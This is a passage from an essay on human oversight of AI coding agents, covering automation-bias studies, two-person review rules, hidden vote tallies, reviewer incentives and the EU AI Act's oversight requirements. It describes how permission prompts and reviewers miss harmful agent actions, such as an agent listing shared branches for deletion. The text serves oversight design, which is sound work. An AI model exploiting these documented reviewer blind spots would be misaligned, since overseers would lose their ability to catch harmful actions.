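| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards do better than one in every column, so the dispute is about the third and later guards. Bunn found Sagan's subtraction implausible, because many sites employ large forces without any sign of collapse, but had no data for the alternatives either. Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks, which test guards the way planted cases test reviewers. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, dismissed the whole discussion as having little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start from an analysis of the risks.

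Bunn's most useful point for AI review is that a larger guard force can protect against a treacherous guard by requiring that nobody perform a critical task alone. This works only if both people have to agree. If either of two reviewers can approve a dangerous action, adding the second creates another chance for a careless or dishonest person to let it through. The arrangement suggested earlier for covering absences, in which either reviewer can decide, therefore doesn't protect against misses.

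### Following the machine

A reviewer can be independent of colleagues and still follow the AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this automation bias in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 Americans to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten suggestions. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good performance earned a bonus.

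People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect, which is another reason to be cautious about paying reviewers for the errors they catch. The best predictor of performance was an attitude survey from a week earlier. The people most sceptical of AI were better at detecting its errors. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so training reviewers to be sceptical might not have the same benefit.

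The finding about corrections applies to permission prompts. Approving takes one click, while refusing often means explaining to the agent what it should do instead. A button that passes the case to someone else without requiring an explanation would make objecting nearly as easy as approving.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests how strong the bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers did so 80% and 20% of the time. The right suggestions probably raised accuracy, so the wrong ones may have lowered it by less than these gaps, compared with unaided reading. The *International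 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Reviewers are sometimes right to follow an accurate AI. By Anthropic's error rates, fewer than two of the roughly 9,950 actions that auto mode would let through in our example are harmful. A reviewer who knows that auto mode passed an action has good reason to relax, and may make fewer errors overall by doing so, but will rarely catch a harmful action that auto mode missed. A company that wants another chance to catch those actions needs a reviewer who doesn't know auto mode's verdict, and should expect more false alarms.

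### Judging before seeing the answer

The usual remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's advice and could revise their estimate. The study scored each estimate by whether it fell above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38.

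Writing down an answer first did not fully protect these experts from bad advice, and the switches left them with nine fewer correct answers than they started with. The counts don't show whether they would have followed bad advice even more often without a first estimate. Time pressure did not change how often they gave up a right answer, though their estimates were further off when they were hurried.

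A first judgement is more useful if it affects what happens to the case. For example, any objection from the person or the machine could send the case to a third party, with neither able to withdraw the objection. Under that rule, a third party would have reviewed the 38 right answers that experts abandoned, the 29 errors, and every case in which an expert disagreed with the AI and kept their answer. Together, these make up at least 12% of the assessments.

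Judging first also takes more time. In the first screening example, hiding the flags among an equal number of unflagged actions doubled the review time to 7.2 hours. If recording a verdict and comparing it with the machine's takes another 30 seconds per case, the total rises to nine hours. Reviewing all 10,000 actions this way would take 417 hours. Judging first is therefore practical for a small set of dangerous actions but not for every prompt.

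The tool also can't completely hide the AI's opinion, because the agent's request is itself a recommendation. It can still withhold the agent's explanation and the screen's verdict while showing plain facts, such as a list of the files a command would change. Before a risky step, it could also ask the developer what they expect to happen. Someone who has just written down which branches should be deleted will more easily notice that the agent's list includes shared ones.

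### Tallies that everyone can see

DAO voters usually see earlier votes before casting their own. Because Snapshot shows running totals by default, it is hard to tell whether voters there copy the proposer or simply agree. Hiding all votes until the close would prevent copying from the screen, so comparing similar proposals with visible and hidden votes could help separate the two explanations.

Software can hide votes by encrypting them until voting ends. Alternatively, voters can publish a digital fingerprint of their choice and reveal the choice later, much as Truebit's solvers commit to their answers. With the second method, some voters will forget to come back and reveal their choice.

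Compound's 2024 treasury vote is a good argument for hiding the count during voting. Opponents could see that they were far ahead with 34 minutes left, but they lost. If they hadn't seen their lead, some might have gathered more votes. A hidden count would also have prevented the DFINITY Foundation from waiting to see which side was ahead and then joining it, as it did in the Internet Computer's early days. But an open count can also help defenders. At Indexed Finance, people trying to save the treasury could see how many more votes they needed.

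Hiding the count doesn't affect votes that follow a delegate automatically, which made up 70% of the voting power on the two software proposals described earlier. It also doesn't hide what large holders write on the forum. A small review team can avoid these problems more easily by having members decide separately, see each other's verdicts once everyone has finished, and then discuss the differences. But if a member objects to an action that is about to run, the tool should stop the action at once, even though the others will then know that somebody objected.

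### Who can afford to say no

An independent opinion is of little use if the reviewer loses too much by expressing it. One of the two close readers in the first table makes 108 objections in 10,000 cases and catches eight harmful actions, while the other makes four objections and catches three. If a catch is worth $500 to each of them, as before, the second reader gains more overall when each objection costs the reviewer more than about $24, which at $60 an hour is 24 minutes of arguing with an annoyed colleague.

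A manager can discourage refusals without telling anyone to approve. Praising the people who keep work moving is enough, as is requiring a written defence of every refusal but of no approval. Time limits also discourage refusals. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid, even though the examiners keep their formal power to refuse.

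This evidence is about time rather than reporting lines, but the same reasoning applies when reviewers answer to the team whose work they review. If that team's manager has a deadline and also decides the reviewer's pay, the reviewer risks lower pay by refusing, even when the refusal is right. Someone outside the team should set the reviewer's targets and pay. When harm is rare, most refusals will be mistaken, so reviewers should not be penalized for mistaken refusals made in good faith. Managers may sometimes need to overrule a reviewer, but they should do so under their own name so that the company can later count how often each team does it and check what happened next.

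### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An ordinary coding agent often falls outside this category. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard the output, and stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

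The requirement for confirmation by two people is much narrower, covering only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A company should check the amended text before relying on either pair of dates.

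Checking separately is the valuable part of the two-person rule and the hardest to enforce. The children's hospital also had a two-person rule, and nurses followed it for more than nine doses in ten, but they checked independently for only one in a hundred. Knowing about automation bias may not help much. Developers who had heard of security problems with agents did not report approving actions more carefully.

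Two-person rules also take up more of reviewers' time. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year and the staff does not, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the day they fall behind by only 2.6 years. Requiring two reviewers for every case brings that day 2.6 years closer. This is a reason to reserve such rules for the few decisions where a miss would do serious harm.

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues share part of this worry and warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent.

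The mammogram results suggest that Green's conclusion is too pessimistic for trained people with time, good images and a procedure for disagreements. The conclusion seems much more convincing for a developer answering the two-hundredth prompt of the day. Green would require an institution to show that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm. For AI agents, a company could start by measuring how many planted harmful actions its reviewers stop, working first alone and then in pairs.
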